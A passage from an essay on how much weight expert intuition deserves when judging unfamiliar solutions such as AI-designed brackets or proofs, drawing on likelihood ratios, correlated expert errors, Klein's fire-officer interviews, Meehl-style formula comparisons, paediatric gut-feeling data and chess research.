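In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) call expert judgment "irreplaceable" for evaluating AI, and cite Kahneman and Klein in support. All five have posts at Forum AI, which builds evaluations out of expert judgment, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

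Their method is to interview experts at length about concrete AI answers, turn the experts' reasoning into written standards, and build an automated judge that applies them. They tried it on AI reporting of the news. Two experts who hadn't helped write the standards sorted the sources the AI cited into types, and agreed well (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The automated judge agreed with the experts about which sources were bad at 0.79 on a similar scale. Two AI systems that had to invent their own standards scored only 0.03 and 0.30.

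These large differences suggest that the experts' standards contained something the AI systems didn't work out for themselves. But every score measures agreement with experts, so a judge that copied the experts' mistake about a source would score higher for it. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that expert consensus isn't the same as objective truth. Telling a scholarly source from a commercial one is also a familiar task, and no one in the study had to judge a solution unlike those they had seen before.

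They also apply Kahneman and Klein's conditions generously, suggesting that fields such as intelligence analysis and financial risk assessment arguably contain important tasks that meet the conditions. Yet they cite James Shanteau's review of professions, which, as Kahneman and Klein report, listed intelligence analysts among the professionals who perform poorly despite their experience.

However, Goldfarb and colleagues mostly defend judgment that is much closer to deliberate checking than to intuition, because their experts write down reasons that other people can apply and dispute. Where no test can settle a question, such as whether a news summary is neutral, somebody has to decide what a good answer would be. One can accept that experts are indispensable for this and still give little weight to an expert's instant dislike of a strange proof.

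### Deriving the likelihood ratio

How little depends on two rates, which are how often the expert rejects wrong solutions and how often she rejects correct ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how to combine them with the base rate. Write W for "the solution is wrong", C for "the solution is correct" and R for "the expert rejects it". P(W | R) is then the probability that a solution is wrong, given that she rejected it. By Bayes' rule:

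P(W | R) = P(R | W) · P(W) / P(R)

P(C | R) = P(R | C) · P(C) / P(R)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(R), which is hard to estimate directly:

P(W | R) / P(C | R) = [P(R | W) / P(R | C)] × [P(W) / P(C)]

The left side is the odds, after the rejection, that the solution is wrong. The last bracket is the odds before the rejection, which come from the base rate. The rejection multiplies those odds by the middle bracket, the likelihood ratio.

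Two hypothetical reviewers, Ruth and Martin, each reject 90% of wrong solutions. Ruth also rejects 10% of correct ones, so she is 9 times as likely to reject a wrong solution as a correct one. Martin rejects 70% of correct ones, so his ratio is only about 1.3. A manager who counted only the wrong solutions each reviewer caught would think them equally good.

Suppose Ruth and Martin each judge 200 solutions, half of them wrong. Ruth rejects 90 wrong ones and 10 correct ones, so 90% of her rejections are right. Martin rejects 90 wrong ones and 70 correct ones, so only 56% of his rejections are right, which is barely better than the 50% he would get by rejecting solutions at random. The table gives the probability that a solution is wrong after each possible verdict, for two base rates.

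| Wrong beforehand | Ruth rejects | Martin rejects | Ruth accepts | Martin accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 56% | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 50% | 75% |

If 90% of solutions are wrong to begin with, one that Martin rejects has a 92% chance of being wrong, even though he rejects most good solutions too. His rejection adds little doubt, but the solution was already doubtful, so it would be a mistake to go ahead without other evidence in its favor.

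Martin's approval is worth more than his disapproval. He accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so he is three times as likely to accept a solution if it is correct. When half the solutions are wrong, his approval raises the probability that a solution is correct from 50% to 75%, while his rejection lowers it only to 44%. A manager who dismisses Martin's judgment because he seems to dislike everything should therefore take his approval seriously, though he will approve only 40 of the 200 solutions.

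An expert's confidence in a rejection adds evidence only if it is more common when the expert is right. Suppose Martin feels certain about half of his rejections, including 45 of the 90 wrong solutions he rejects and 35 of the 70 correct ones. The ratio for his certain rejections is 45 to 35, or about 1.3, the same as for all his rejections, so his certainty adds no evidence.

### How a good expert's ratio can fall

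Ruth could end up much like Martin without losing any skill. Suppose she joins a team that uses an AI system whose solutions look strange to her two thirds of the time, the correct ones as often as the wrong ones. She judges the familiar-looking third as well as ever but rejects everything strange. She then rejects 70% of the correct solutions (all of the strange two thirds and a tenth of the rest) and about 97% of the wrong ones, so her ratio drops from 9 to about 1.4.

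That average combines two very different ratios. When Ruth rejects a familiar-looking solution, her ratio is still 9, and her colleagues should listen. When she rejects a strange one, it is exactly 1, because she would have rejected it whether or not it worked. Her overall score doesn't separate the two cases, so to judge a particular rejection, her colleagues need to know which kind of solution it was.

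Her ratio would fall further if the AI's mistakes looked convincing, as Tao says they do, because she would then reject fewer of the wrong solutions. If she rejected only half of those and still rejected 70% of the correct ones, her ratio would be about 0.7, so her rejection would be slight evidence that a solution was correct. This could happen, but assuming it of a real expert without data would be rash.

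If a bracket has already passed a stress simulation, the base rate has to be the share of bad parts among those that pass, and Ruth's two rates have to come from such parts as well. Her ratio of 9 might come from spotting struts that are too thin. The simulation catches those too, so she might do no better than Martin on the parts that pass. If she is good at spotting heat problems that the simulation ignores, her ratio may hold up well. The rates in these examples are illustrative. Real ones have to come from tests in which somebody establishes separately whether each solution is correct.

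### Why agreement among similar experts adds little

Consulting more experts could make up for the weakness of each one's judgment if their errors were independent. If ten reviewers like Martin all rejected a solution, their likelihood ratios of about 1.3 would multiply to about 12, which would raise the probability that the solution is wrong from 50% to above 92%.

But if all ten learned from the same kind of work and reject whatever looks strange, they will all reject a strange solution whether it is right or wrong, and the tenth rejection adds no more than the second. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. For two experts, X and Y, who both reject a solution, the combined ratio is

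[P(X rejects | W) / P(X rejects | C)] × [P(Y rejects | X rejects, W) / P(Y rejects | X rejects, C)]

If Y is just as likely to go along with X when the solution is correct as when it is wrong, the second bracket equals 1 and Y contributes nothing. This holds whether Y goes along 80% of the time or 40%, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. It can also happen when X and Y have never met, because both may take their views from the same third person or group, which Goldman thinks is very common within a field. The philosopher Zach Barnett similarly argues that if one could have been certain in advance that twenty people would agree, their shared opinion is worth only as much as one of theirs.

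Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general. It might fail, for example, if Y follows X because he has watched her be right for years, since his agreement then gives an outsider some evidence of how reliable X is. That evidence matters when the outsider doesn't know X's record, but much less when the worry is that X and Y learned the same habits from the same brackets.

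Most real groups fall somewhere between copies and strangers. For numerical estimates, there is a formula for the number of independent experts who would be worth as much as a group of J experts whose errors all correlate at r:

n = J / [1 + (J − 1) · r]

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that correlation between experts limits how much information a group can add. With a correlation of 0.6, ten experts are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand about 1.7. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for large groups, 1/r, where r is the correlation.

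Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), collect correlations between the judgments of real experts. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies in medicine found 0.76 to 0.79, and some in sports forecasting found up to 0.97. These are correlations between opinions, not errors. Two people who are always right would agree perfectly without making any errors, so putting these figures straight into the formula would undervalue the experts.

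Researchers have directly measured correlated errors among AI judges, the obvious substitute for a panel of people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had ten AI judges choose the better of two answers. Their errors had an average correlation of only 0.21, yet the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when they were unanimous. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and that adding more judges like them could not have raised this above about 2.6. Neither result establishes how correlated human experts' errors are, but together they show that even modest correlations can sharply reduce the value of a panel.

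Dependence between experts' errors most weakens the argument that so many experts can't all be wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, the chance that all fourteen are wrong about the same question is around 5 in 100 million. If the hidden scores that determine whether each adviser is right have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 1.5%.

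A more varied panel would do better. Goldman says another expert can add something by reaching her view by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or by checking a colleague's reasons for faults that the colleague missed. For a strange bracket, a specialist in heat and a machinist would probably contribute more than two further structural engineers. Similarly, Broomell and Budescu cite Hogarth's result that an expert who thinks differently from the group can be a better addition than one with a slightly better record.

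A dissenter from within the group also deserves attention. If nine engineers with the same training reject a bone-like bracket, a tenth rejection is predictable. But a tenth engineer who accepts it has gone against a habit she shares with the others, so her reasons are probably worth hearing before asking an eleventh engineer.

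## Interviews with working experts and comparisons with outcomes

The error rates for Ruth and Martin were made up. Rates for real experts are harder to find, and much of the research behind expert intuition's good reputation doesn't include them. Klein and his colleagues mostly asked experts about incidents they had handled. Meehl and his successors compared experts' judgments with what later happened, so they could count mistakes.

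### How fire commanders choose

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco first presented their study of fire officers in 1986 and reported it in full in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988). The study drew on interviews with 26 officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back over it, asking at each point what he had seen and what else he could have done. The interviews covered 32 incidents and 156 decision points.

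The officers rarely felt that they had decided anything. Most couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one that a novice might be foolish enough to consider. At 127 of the 156 points, the officer had recognised the situation as typical and known what to do. He had compared options at only 18, and at the other 11 he had put together a new plan. Klein and his co-workers called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. It works roughly like this:

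1. The commander recognises a familiar kind of situation. This gives him a goal, some cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual response.
2. If he has doubts about the match, he imagines carrying out that response.
3. If it works in his imagination, he orders it. If he sees a snag, he tries to repair the plan. If he can't repair it, he drops it and considers the next most typical response.
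4. If the fire then does something unexpected, he reconsiders what kind of situation he is in.

One officer went through most of these steps in under a minute. He had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. The standard harness snaps on from the front. He imagined turning her over to fit it and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He imagined fitting it from behind and thought this would strain her back. A rescue strap had the same problems. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckle easily from behind, and he called for one.

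The belt was made for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat. The woman slipped through it and fell, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. When he imagined using the belt, he had considered the strain on her back but not the fit, much as McClelland's software tested brackets for stress but not for heat.

The most famous incident in the study involved a firefighter who led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water did less than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, while Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a mismatch between this fire and the ones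 he knew, in which heat, noise and the effect of water went together.

This is probably the best story in favour of acting on an unexplained feeling. But he had detected an anomaly without knowing what was wrong, and leaving the house for a few minutes would have done fairly little harm if he had been mistaken. An engineer who permanently rejects a strange bracket loses more if she is mistaken.

One fire in the study, which burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station, was new to everybody, and Klein and colleagues did not consider the local firefighters experts on it. The officers compared options or made up new ones at 12 of 22 decision points in this fire, and at 17 of 134 in all the other incidents. They also had hours to think and usually consulted each other, and the extra time may explain much of the difference. The comparison therefore gives only limited support to the encouraging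 idea that experts generally deliberate more when they have no pattern to rely on.

Doctors seem to decide in a similar way. In *Expert decision-making in clinicians*, Irvine, Van Der Meer and Megiddo (2025) studied 67 decisions by UK hospital doctors taking telephone referrals of urgent patients. Usually a single solution came to mind, and the doctor then consciously tested it. Senior doctors sometimes came up with a new solution, which the trainees never did. But Irvine and colleagues point out that nobody has evaluated how effective such decisions are.

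### How interviewers found the nurses' cues

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter also used interviews in their 1993 study of the neonatal nurses who could tell that an infant had an infection before the blood test came back. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, they worked with 22 nurses, who averaged 13 years' experience. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, so the interviewers stopped asking about the skill in general and asked about particular infants. The nurses' accounts of those cases contained the cues.

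Kahneman and Klein report that Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and then turned them into a training programme for new nurses. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) reports interviews with a similar result for necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of low-birth-weight infants. Experienced nurses knew things about the disease that the nursing textbooks of the time left out.

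Interviews can show that an expert is reacting to something specific, even when she believes she just knows. They can also turn a feeling into a claim that others can check. One fire officer expected smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the source of the fire. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was somewhere else. A researcher could test that rule on many fires.

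The agreement of the second hospital's nurses is weaker evidence than such a test, because nurses at both hospitals could have learned the same cues from similar teachers, whether or not those cues were accurate.

### What the interviews leave out

Klein and colleagues wrote that they were studying how the officers decided, not whether they decided correctly. They came across some errors of judgment but had no way to calculate an error rate.

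Suppose a nurse remembers ten infants who worried her and turned out to be seriously ill. She may also have worried about ten infants who were fine, or about a thousand. She is unlikely to mention an infant who worried her for an hour and then recovered, because there isn't much of a story to tell. The likelihood ratio depends on how often she worries about healthy infants, which can't be learned from her ten stories.

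Hindsight makes this worse, because once the firefighter knew that the floor had collapsed, the heat and the quiet were bound to seem significant. If the floor had held, he might have forgotten both. The choice of incidents also favoured success, since only 5 of the 32 included a disappointing outcome. Some fire departments decided which officers the researchers could speak to.

Relying on colleagues to identify the experts is another weakness, because colleagues can't take account of errors that nobody discovered. Irvine and her co-authors, for example, assumed that the senior doctors were experts because their peers recognised them as such.

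Klein and colleagues' interview methods were also loose in that they never formally measured whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. But they looked for deliberate comparison first and asked about other ways of deciding only when they couldn't find it, so their main finding went against the way they had set up the questions.

The obvious remedy is to record the expert's hunch about every case before anyone knows the outcome. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four adult hospital units rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, with 169 cases of deterioration or other bad outcomes, the nurses' worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. Because the nurses rated every patient, researchers can also count the patients who worried a nurse but then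 did well.

### Experts against formulas

In Meehl's 1954 review, formulas beat human judges almost every time at predicting outcomes as varied as success at university, violence and relapse into crime. Meehl thought clinicians did worse partly because they ignored base rates. For example, they might judge a patient dangerous but forget how few patients ever become violent. He later published an article explaining why he had stopped going to case conferences, where his colleagues relied on intuition and, in his view, neglected elementary statistics.

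In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality-test profiles of 861 patients, whom other people had already diagnosed independently, and asked which patients were psychotic and which neurotic. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave each of the test's eleven scales, and built a formula for each clinician using those weights. He then had the clinicians and the formulas judge new cases. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

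A formula built this way uses no information that the clinician lacks. Kahneman and Klein see human inconsistency as the only plausible explanation for why it can be more accurate than she is. A clinician may give the same scale more weight in the morning than in the afternoon, while the formula always applies her average weighting.

In the lens model, a formula fitted to a judge's own ratings is perfectly consistent (Rs = 1), but it loses whatever accuracy she gained from cues that the researcher didn't list. At the average values that Karelaia and Hogarth found, inconsistency lowers the judge's accuracy by about 0.13. With the average C for experts, 0.17, unlisted cues raise it by only about 0.06. She would need a C of roughly 0.35 to match her own formula.

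Removing the inconsistency wouldn't help much with a strange bracket, though, because the formula would still use the engineer's outdated weights. In the earlier example where her weights no longer fit, perfect consistency would raise her accuracy only from 0.16 to 0.18.

In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons between people and formulas, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and neither had a clear advantage in 65. Formulas had some of their largest leads in predicting university grades, suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric hospital stays. These results favor formulas less strongly than Meehl's did, since the clinicians beat or roughly matched the formula in 73 comparisons. But when the two perform equally well, the formula is usually cheaper to use.

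Kahneman and Klein don't conclude from this that clinicians are incompetent, since most of the tasks were noisy and the formulas were often wrong too. The studies also didn't show clinicians missing a strong, simple cue that the formula used. People generally find such cues with enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas do better with weak cues, which are hard for people to notice and apply consistently. They can also do better when a task is so predictable that a person's main problem is a lapse of attention, as with the automatic trains at airports.

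Karelaia and Hogarth's later meta-analysis supports this explanation. It confirmed that formulas built from a judge's own ratings generally predict outcomes more accurately than the judge does, and that much of formulas' advantage over people comes from being more consistent.

Tetlock's study of political forecasts is more damaging to experts than any of these, because his experts forecast no better than newspaper readers, whereas a clinician who loses to a formula may still be far better than a layperson. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task.

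### Professions with and without real expertise

Shanteau's 1992 review sorted professions as follows.

| What Shanteau found | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
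| Both, depending on the task | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Many people in the first row judge things that stay much the same while they look at them, such as soil, grain or a photograph. Most people in the second row try to predict what other people will do. Shanteau's explanation, like Kahneman and Klein's later one, included predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback, but he also thought it helped if the thing being judged didn't change.

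AI solutions look promising on that last point, because a bracket or a proof doesn't change while an expert examines it. Physicists and mathematicians are also both in the first row. But Shanteau was writing in 1992 about experts judging the usual material of their professions, so a mathematician's place in that row is weak evidence of how well she would judge a proof with mistakes that no human would make.

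Experts also differ in how well they know their own chances of being right. A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Most people are not well calibrated. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration, and their working conditions help explain it. A forecaster gives a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain, and finds out the next day whether it rained. She makes many of these forecasts. Most usefully, she sees the outcome whatever she predicted, so she learns as much from forecasting dry weather as from forecasting rain.

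Doctors have a harder time than forecasters learning how accurate their judgments are. They seldom have to put a number on a diagnosis. If a doctor sends a child home, she may never hear that the child recovered, or that the child got worse and the parents went straight to a hospital. If she refers the child, the hospital runs tests that it would not otherwise have run. A doctor's "probably" is therefore likely to be less reliable than a forecaster's 70%, even if the doctor is just as able.

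### A gut feeling with a measured likelihood ratio

Even so, researchers have measured one kind of medical intuition and found it informative. In *Signs and symptoms in children with a serious infection*, Van den Bruel, Bruyninckx and colleagues (2005) first interviewed parents and doctors of seriously ill children about what they had noticed before the diagnosis, hoping to find new warning signs. Because all of these children were seriously ill, the interviews couldn't show how common the same signs were in children with a cold.

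In a second study, *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) analysed 3,890 consecutive visits by children and teenagers with acute illnesses to general practitioners and community paediatricians in Flanders. At the end of each visit, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the history and examination. The doctor also recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why. A panel that hadn't seen these answers later determined that only 21 of the children had gone into hospital with a serious infection.

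In 3,369 cases, the doctor's clinical impression was that the child's illness wasn't serious. These cases are the closest comparison to a bracket that has passed its stress analysis but still bothers the engineer. The table shows the children's outcomes.

| Gut feeling that something was wrong | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Present or unsure | 2 | 44 |
| Absent | 4 | 3,319 |

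The doctors had the feeling for 2 of the 6 children with serious infections (33%) and for 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, nearly three times Ruth's. But 44 of the 46 children who gave the doctors this feeling had no serious infection.

Both figures are correct, because an expert's alarm can be excellent evidence and still be wrong nearly every time when the condition is rare. Only about 0.2% of these children had a serious infection, and the gut feeling raised the probability to about 4%. If half of them had been seriously ill, a feeling with the same likelihood ratio would have raised it to 96%.

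The ratio is uncertain because it depends on six sick children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. If the doctors had missed one of the two children they worried about, the ratio would have been about 13, which would still be useful. However, *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* involved in late hospital admission also describes a study in which gut feeling did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection, although doctors had that feeling more often about children who turned out to have such an infection.

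The result may also be biased, because doctors referred children more often when they had a bad feeling about them, and a hospital that tests more children finds more infections. Van den Bruel and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the ratio was similar among children whom the doctors had at first thought not seriously ill and were less likely to refer.

Much of the doctor's gut feeling came from the parents, who had watched the child for years. When parents said that this illness was different from anything their child had had before, the odds that the doctor had a gut feeling were about 36 times higher, after allowing for other signs. Drowsiness, convulsions and a child who didn't laugh also contributed. The engineer judging a new kind of bracket can't ask anyone with that much experience of it.

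Senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than those of junior doctors, which counts against the idea that practice improves intuition. Senior doctors also had such feelings less often. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors come to include the relevant signs in their ordinary assessment, so fewer signs remain to cause unexplained worry. Scarce feedback could also explain why accuracy didn't improve with experience. Doctors saw a serious infection in only about one of every 185 visits and heard little about the children who went home, so they might learn little about judging these cases even over a long career.

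The study checked these hunches against outcomes for sick children in primary care. It warns against assuming the same figures for adults or in other settings.

They also don't recommend sending every such child to hospital. They want a doctor with a bad feeling to examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague and tell the parents what to watch for. These steps are minor compared with missing a case of meningitis, so they make sense even though the feeling is usually wrong. An engineer who scrapped parts on a feeling that was right equally often would throw away 22 good brackets for every bad one. If she ordered another test instead, she could act on her feeling without losing any good brackets.

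### Why the two bodies of evidence seemed to clash

The fire officers and Goldberg's clinicians were doing very different jobs, which may be why they seem to support opposite views of experts. A fire officer sees within a minute whether the smoke has changed colour, while a clinician who diagnoses a patient from a personality test may wait months for any sign, possibly an ambiguous one, of whether she was right. Given Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, we would expect the officer to have better intuition.

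Researchers in the two traditions also judged the two groups by different standards. A fire captain counts as an expert if colleagues say the fire would have spread further with someone else in charge. The best of Goldberg's clinicians could easily have passed a test like that and still been less accurate than a formula made from her own judgments.

The difference in standards can't explain everything, however. Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists were no better at diagnosis than psychology students. Outperforming students is a much easier standard to meet than outperforming the best formula, so the task itself seems to have been the larger problem for these clinicians.

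The fire officers were never compared with a formula, and it would have been hard to build one for their work. Kahneman and Klein say a formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The rescue of a woman hanging from a road sign meets almost none of these requirements. In the studies where formulas outperformed experts, the researchers had plenty of similar cases, and the experts and formulas judged them separately. Experts who can see a formula's advice and set it aside are in a different situation.

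A formula fitted to thousands of plate-and-rib brackets would be unreliable for a bone-like one for much the same reason as the engineer's intuition, since neither is based on similar cases. A stress simulation doesn't need similar cases because it calculates from the shape of the part and the properties of the metal. That makes it a fairer comparison for her intuition than any formula of Meehl's kind.

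## Experiments and chess records on feedback, unfamiliar cases and confidence

Fire officers find out sooner than clinicians whether they were right, but they also do different work under different pressures. So comparing the two professions can't show how much the feedback itself matters. In an experiment, researchers can change only the feedback. But most of the tasks are small and artificial, and most of the participants are students.

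### Learning from noisy cues

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer spent years studying a simple task. A person sees a number, uses it to predict a second number, and then learns the right answer. Chance also affects the second number, so even the best rule will usually be a little off. In his 1980 article *In One Word: Not from Experience*, Brehmer argued that people do badly at such tasks because they look for a rule that always works. They try one and drop it when it fails. When they run out of rules to try, they tend to conclude that no rule exists.

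Telling people that the relation was only probabilistic did not make them change their strategies in the four experiments of *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks* (Brehmer and Kuylenstierna, 1978). An engineer learning from test results has the same difficulty, since a good design can fail because of a flaw in the metal and a bad one can survive a gentle test.

People seem to be better at discovering which cues matter. In the two studies in *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments*, 36 college students learned to predict the behaviour of a computer display, which depended on four to six cues. Nobody had pointed out several of these cues, but the students used the outcomes to find them. The neonatal nurses had similarly picked up signs of infection that the textbooks left out.

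The way feedback is scored also affects learning. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, had 121 people play a computer game. On each trial, a player saw a value W and chose a number Q. The computer compared Q with a correct value D and awarded points:

points = 500 − a·(Q − D)²

The players didn't know this formula, only that they should score as many points as possible. D depended almost entirely on W (the correlation was 0.99), so the environment was almost perfectly regular. The experimenters varied a, which sets the penalty for a miss. The table shows the results for the second set of thirty trials.

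| Scoring | Points for a miss of 50 | Players averaging above zero | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (a = 0.01) | 475 | 68% | 150 |
| Intermediate (a = 0.05) | 375 | 46% | 106 |
| Severe (a = 0.5) | −750 | 5% | 161 |

Under lenient scoring, good and bad answers earned similar points, so the players had less to learn from. Severe scoring made nearly every answer look like a failure, and those players answered more erratically. Hogarth and his co-authors attribute this to players abandoning rules that were worth refining.

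Even the best group, the players with intermediate scoring, learned surprisingly little. D averaged 380, with a standard deviation of about 140, so someone who ignored W and answered 380 every time would have missed by about 112 on average. These players had immediate feedback on every trial and barely beat that. One reason may be that the score showed how far off they were, but not in which direction. Two other figures on the screen revealed the direction, but the players had to work out what they meant. Similarly, an engineer who hears only that a design "did badly in review" doesn't learn which way to change it.

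### Delayed feedback

Kahneman and Klein wanted feedback to be rapid as well as clear. Experiments with delayed feedback suggest speed matters most for knowledge people can't put into words.

These experiments use two kinds of category. In one, a simple rule separates the groups, such as "steep lines belong to group A". In the other, the person has to combine two features, such as a line's length and angle, in a way that is hard to describe. *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003) found that delaying feedback by a few seconds made people less accurate with the second kind but not the first. *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning* (Smith, Boomer and colleagues) held all feedback back until the end of each block of trials. People still learned the simple rules, but they did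 not learn the hard-to-describe categories at all and fell back on simple rules that didn't fit.

Psychologists disagree about what this means. *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning* (Ell, Ing and Maddox, 2009) found that delayed feedback can also harm the learning of simple rules when people must hold a lot in memory. *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning* (Dunn, Newell and Kalish, 2012) used four experiments to question whether such results show two separate learning systems. The contrast can also disappear when both kinds of category involve two features.

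The laboratory results may not apply to the bracket engineer, who waits months or years for feedback rather than seconds, and who has drawings and test reports to remind her what she noticed. Still, if delay mainly harms knowledge that people can't state, experts in fields with slow feedback may have learned more explicit rules than reliable feelings. That would be a reason to give somewhat more weight to an objection she can explain than to one she can't, even though skilled judges often can't explain their judgments.

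### Building a kind environment

Experience can also mislead people when the cases they learn from differ from the cases they later judge. Knowing about the mismatch doesn't necessarily help. Hogarth and colleagues point out that, even in theory, it is unclear how people should correct for cases they have never seen.

Supplying the missing cases may work better. In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) gave participants probability problems that people usually get wrong and let them watch a computer simulate the outcomes one after another. The participants' judgments became quite accurate, and they were confident in their answers. The engineer could learn similarly from a program that simulated loading hundreds of bone-like parts until they broke, including parts she would have rejected. But if the simulation left out heat, she would learn to ignore heat and be just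 as confident.

### Intuition against analysis

If experience improves intuition, it should help people most when they rely on intuition. In *When should I trust my gut?*, Dane, Rockmann and Pratt (2012) tested this with two tasks that people can't easily break into parts. Participants judged the difficulty of basketball shots in one study and whether designer handbags were genuine in the other. Some had to go by their first impression, while others had to analyse. In both studies, intuition did better relative to analysis among people with high expertise than among those with low expertise.

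Analysis may still have been more accurate than intuition, even for the experts. If novices were right 50% of the time by intuition and 60% by analysis, and experts 69% and 70%, expertise would have narrowed the gap without closing it. The experts also had a fair amount of experience with the sport or the handbags, but were not professional coaches or authenticators.

The handbag task favours intuition in another way. A forger tries to copy the original, so any feature that looks wrong to an experienced owner is probably a mistake. The bracket software isn't designed to copy human designs, so an engineer who rejected its parts for looking different from her own would reject sound ones. Her task is also easier to break up than the handbag owners' task, because she can consider the load, the fit and the heat separately.

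### Chess boards without familiar patterns

Chess lets researchers test how much of an expert's skill depends on familiar structure. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

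When Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed the experiments in 1996, they found that strong players generally did remember random boards a little better than weak players. In a 2017 meta-analysis covering several fields, Giovanni Sala and Gobet found a correlation of about 0.41 between expertise and memory for random material. They attribute this to small groups of chess pieces or other items that are familiar to experts and occur by chance even in random arrangements.

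A bone-like bracket probably gives the engineer more to recognize than a random chess position gives a master, because the bolt holes are where she expects them and the software has put metal where the load needs it. But remembering a position is different from judging it. A master who can't remember a random position could still work out, given time, whether the white queen is under attack.

In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested the judgment of 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. The players saw 56 positions from recent professional games for five seconds each and rated them on a seven-point scale, from a decisive advantage for Black to one for White. The researchers then compared these ratings with a chess program's. The average error was 1.58 points for candidate masters and 1.17 for world-class players. Elo ratings, which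 measure a player's strength from game results, accounted for 44% of the variation in error. The stronger players took no longer to answer.

So skill makes a large difference to what a chess player sees in five seconds. The errors themselves are also large. The researchers used equal numbers of positions from each of the seven levels, so someone who answered "equal" every time would have had an average error of about 1.71. The candidate masters, who are far better than almost anyone who plays chess, did only slightly better than that by this measure. (Always answering "equal" would of course never reveal who was winning.)

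Players were less accurate when the board was crowded or one side was far ahead. Chassy and his co-authors suggest that players seldom study lopsided positions because opponents usually resign before playing them out. If so, even elite players' intuition is weaker where they have had less practice. But cautious guessing could also explain the larger errors in lopsided positions, since a player who guesses near the middle of the scale will be further off when the right answer is at one end. The researchers also admit that they had few positions of each type.

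### Why grandmasters need time

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave chess players five minutes to find the best move in tactical positions while thinking aloud. The stronger players finally chose the first move they had mentioned in 73% of the easy positions but only 22% of the difficult ones, compared with 50% and 25% for the weaker players. A computer check showed that the final moves were better than the first ones, especially in difficult positions. If chess experts relied mainly on recognition, they would gain little from thinking longer.

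Chassy and colleagues object that players in such experiments often spend a couple of minutes looking at the position before they suggest anything, so the first move they mention isn't purely intuitive. This is a fair point, but it may well strengthen the case for deliberation. If players had already given the first move some thought, a snap judgment would probably have been worse, and the benefit of thinking would be larger than Moxley and colleagues measured.

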